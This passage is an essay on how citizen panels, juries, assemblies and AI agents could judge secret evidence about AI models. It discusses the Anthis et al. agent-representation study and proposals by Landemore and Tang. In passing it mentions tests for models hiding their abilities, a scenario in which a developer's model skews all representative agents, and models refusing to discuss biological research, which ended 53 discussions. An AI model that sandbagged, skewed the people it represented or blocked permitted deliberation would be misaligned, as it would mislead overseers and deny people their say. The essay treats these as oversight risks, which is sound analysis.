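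Another option is to show the evidence to a few people who aren't specialists. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a representative council of 100 Americans who would serve for two years and choose among constitutions for AI models. Before starting, members would spend three months learning about AI. This would reduce their lack of specialised knowledge, but experts in government and industry would compile the training materials and could pass on their own errors. Developers would also have to trust the members with any secrets they were shown.

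Courts already show secret evidence to randomly selected people. In 2014 and 2015, two London juries heard the terrorism case against Erol Incedal largely in secret. The first couldn't agree on the main charge, and the second acquitted him of it, so ordinary people can hear secret evidence and still decide against the government that supplied it. But jurors don't explain their verdicts, and people who never saw the evidence can't tell whether the second jury was right.

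Some evidence suggests that juries cope with difficult material. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials, and the judges agreed with the juries in about 78 per cent. Disagreement was no more common when the judges thought the evidence hard to understand. But agreeing with a judge doesn't prove a jury right, and probably few of those trials involved anything as unfamiliar as a test of whether an AI model is hiding its abilities.

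Under a 1980 American law, a judge may let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant can make substantially the same defence with it. Similarly, an independent official could read the full evidence about an AI model and check whether a summary would let an assembly reach the same decision. The summary could omit the instructions for making a pathogen, but it would have to include how many amateurs succeeded in following them.

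A legislative intelligence committee's ability to judge secret evidence depends heavily on the terms of access. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's committee, received a briefing on a secret programme of warrantless surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he couldn't consult his staff or outside lawyers. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, but the public heard nothing of his doubts until newspapers exposed the programme in 2005.

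The same committee did much better when its staff could read original documents. They examined more than six million pages of records on the CIA's treatment of prisoners after the September 11 attacks. In 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, concluding that the agency had repeatedly given Congress and the White House inaccurate information. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed parts of it. The inquiry took more than five years, including months of argument over redactions, and the full report is still classified.

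A lay panel would therefore need a briefing, its own technical staff and the right to ask for documents. It would also need a way to raise an alarm without revealing secrets, which Rockefeller lacked. Even with these, an inquiry lasting years would come too late for a decision about releasing a model.

A larger panel is more likely to reflect the public's view, but also more likely to leak the evidence. Suppose that 60 per cent of the public would reject a certain risk if they knew the facts, and that each panel member independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them. A randomly chosen panel of 11 would have about a 75 per cent chance of a majority against the risk and a 10 per cent chance of a leak. With 101 members, those chances would rise to about 98 and 64 per cent.

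| Randomly selected members | Chance that the panel's majority rejects the risk, as the public would | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 75% | 10% |
| 25 | 85% | 22% |
| 101 | 98% | 64% |

A jury-sized panel keeps secrets fairly well but is often unrepresentative of the public. One solution is for a small panel to examine the secret evidence and certify a summary, which a large assembly then uses to decide what risk is acceptable. The panel needn't be representative, because its task is to judge whether the summary is honest.

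### AI agents that see the evidence on people's behalf

An AI agent could in principle represent a person inside a secure computer system. The agent would interview the person about their values, read evidence the person isn't allowed to see, argue with other people's agents and help write a policy. Only the policy would leave the system. Agents could represent thousands of people this way without giving any of them secret information they could leak.

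In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea at Google DeepMind. They recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and asked them to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For privacy, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

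Each participant tried three methods in random order. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy without a discussion.

On a simple ten-point scale, participants gave direct discussion an average satisfaction score of 7.6, representation by an agent 6.9, and the single model 6.1. Representation therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the single model and direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues report that it closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap when measured with a longer questionnaire, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

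Participants also changed their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after watching their agent. The study had no correct budget for comparison, so nobody can tell whether these changes were improvements. It also used no restricted evidence and did not include group discussion. Participants were evenly divided on whether they would prefer group discussion to using an agent.

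Further experiments with simulated people suggest caution, because agents gained influence from factors unrelated to being right. In nearly 6,000 discussions, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their wishes in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Four in five of the human participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate such a system.

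The agents may also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues asked them to write rules for groups of AI agents, with no fixed budget to divide, discussions ended at the earliest possible point because every agent was already satisfied. Such short discussions would be a poor way to find a hazard known to only one participant. Another 53 discussions failed because the models refused to talk about biological research, one of the subjects where secrecy matters most.

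The most serious danger is a bias that all the agents share. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would reject a risk if they saw the evidence. If each agent has a random 10 per cent chance of misjudging its person's decision, about 58 per cent of the agents still reject the risk. But if the model they all run on leads a fifth of the agents that should reject the risk to accept it, and causes no errors in the other direction, only 48 per cent reject it. The majority result would then be wrong however many people had agents, and the developer under examination might have built the model.

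People can't check their agents' decision by reading the restricted evidence, but they could test the agents beforehand. Organisers could take evidence that is no longer secret, let people study it and decide for themselves, and compare their decisions with those of their agents. Close agreement would be a reason to trust the agents with similar cases. This test would measure only how faithfully the agents represent people. To test accuracy, organisers would need cases whose outcomes are known.

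In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's essay collection *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace people's participation with an algorithm's version of their views. Anthis and colleagues likewise recommend using agents to extend human participation instead of replacing it. But where the evidence must stay secret, the people being simulated can't take part directly, so the realistic alternative to simulation may be a human representative, such as an evaluator or a juror.

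### Landemore's three-stage consultation

Landemore's August proposal largely avoids restricted evidence, because it asks people what they want from AI: what it should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. She would put these questions to the world through chatbots, since ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people a month.

- The first stage would use AI models to turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, showing where regions disagree.
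- In the second stage, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct the models' reasoning.
- The third stage would hold local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. A global assembly could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

Landemore designed the stages for an uncertain timetable. If several years were available, she would hold in-person assemblies around the world. She had advocated this approach with Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). If time ran out, there would at least be a draft from the first stage.

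The first stage is the hardest to check. Landemore acknowledges that chatbot users aren't representative of humanity, and that nobody could easily trace how a model had turned their answers into a text. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* sets out sensible standards for such summaries. They should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace each conclusion to its source, and be open to challenge by the people they represent. Unlike summaries of secret test results, summaries of people's answers could meet these standards if organisers removed personal details and then published the answers.

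Landemore defends the consultation mainly on grounds of legitimacy. She thinks people are owed a say, and she defends an imperfect first draft by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. Accuracy is a secondary reason, since she expects people in the later stages to notice what the models and earlier participants missed. That is plausible for a list of what people want or fear, but her argument gives no reason to expect better estimates of what an unreleased model can do.

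The constitution wouldn't be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments can violate but may face consequences for ignoring. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* objects that the results of another proposal would bind OpenAI only if the company chose, and argues that real democracy is a struggle over power and resources, which institutions can moderate but not replace with disinterested debate. A representative, well-informed consultation could therefore still change nothing.

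Organisers are already working on parts of the third stage. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizens' deliberation into international AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies in September 2026.

### A global assembly alongside the evaluators

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang made a different case, for a global citizens' assembly, independent of laboratories and governments, that would help slow the race to build more powerful models. The problem they want to solve is that companies and countries might all prefer to slow down together, but each fears that its rivals will continue.

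They compare this to a stag hunt, named after a parable of Rousseau's. Several hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Suppose slowing down together is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 7 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should then slow down only if it thinks its rival is more than 70 per cent likely to do the same.

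Landemore and Tang conclude that each side needs verification and a witness everyone believes. Embedded evaluators can help with verification, but the laboratories appoint them and set the risk thresholds they apply. Landemore and Tang doubt that these evaluators could reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026), Tang adds that voluntary promises penalise the first company to stop. Tang points to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, as a model for shared rules.

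This argument is mainly about trust, but whether trust is justified depends on how accurate the evaluators' reports are. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be slowing down or racing. An evaluator then reports that the rival is slowing down. Evaluators issue that report 90 per cent of the time when it is true. Because the rival chose them, they also issue it 50 per cent of the time when it is false. The report raises the probability that the rival is slowing down to only 64 per cent (0.9/1.4), so the government keeps racing. If evaluators issued false reports only 20 per cent of the time, the probability would be 82 per cent and the government should slow down.

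An assembly that only repeated the evaluator's report would leave the figure at 64 per cent, however representative its members were. To change the figure, it would have to make false reports less likely, for example by choosing the evaluators, setting the thresholds or deciding which redactions were justified. These tasks suit citizens fairly well because they require independence more than technical skill, though members would need expert advice from several countries.

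Secrecy remains an obstacle. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang wants every check on AI to be thoroughly open, so that others can verify what AI is doing. Neither company's terms for its embedded evaluators meet that standard, and rival governments are unlikely to publish details of their most advanced systems. They might accept inspectors from both sides who read a random sample of records and publish only whether each side has kept its promise. No direct evidence yet shows that officials in Washington or Beijing would trust a citizens' assembly more than those inspectors.
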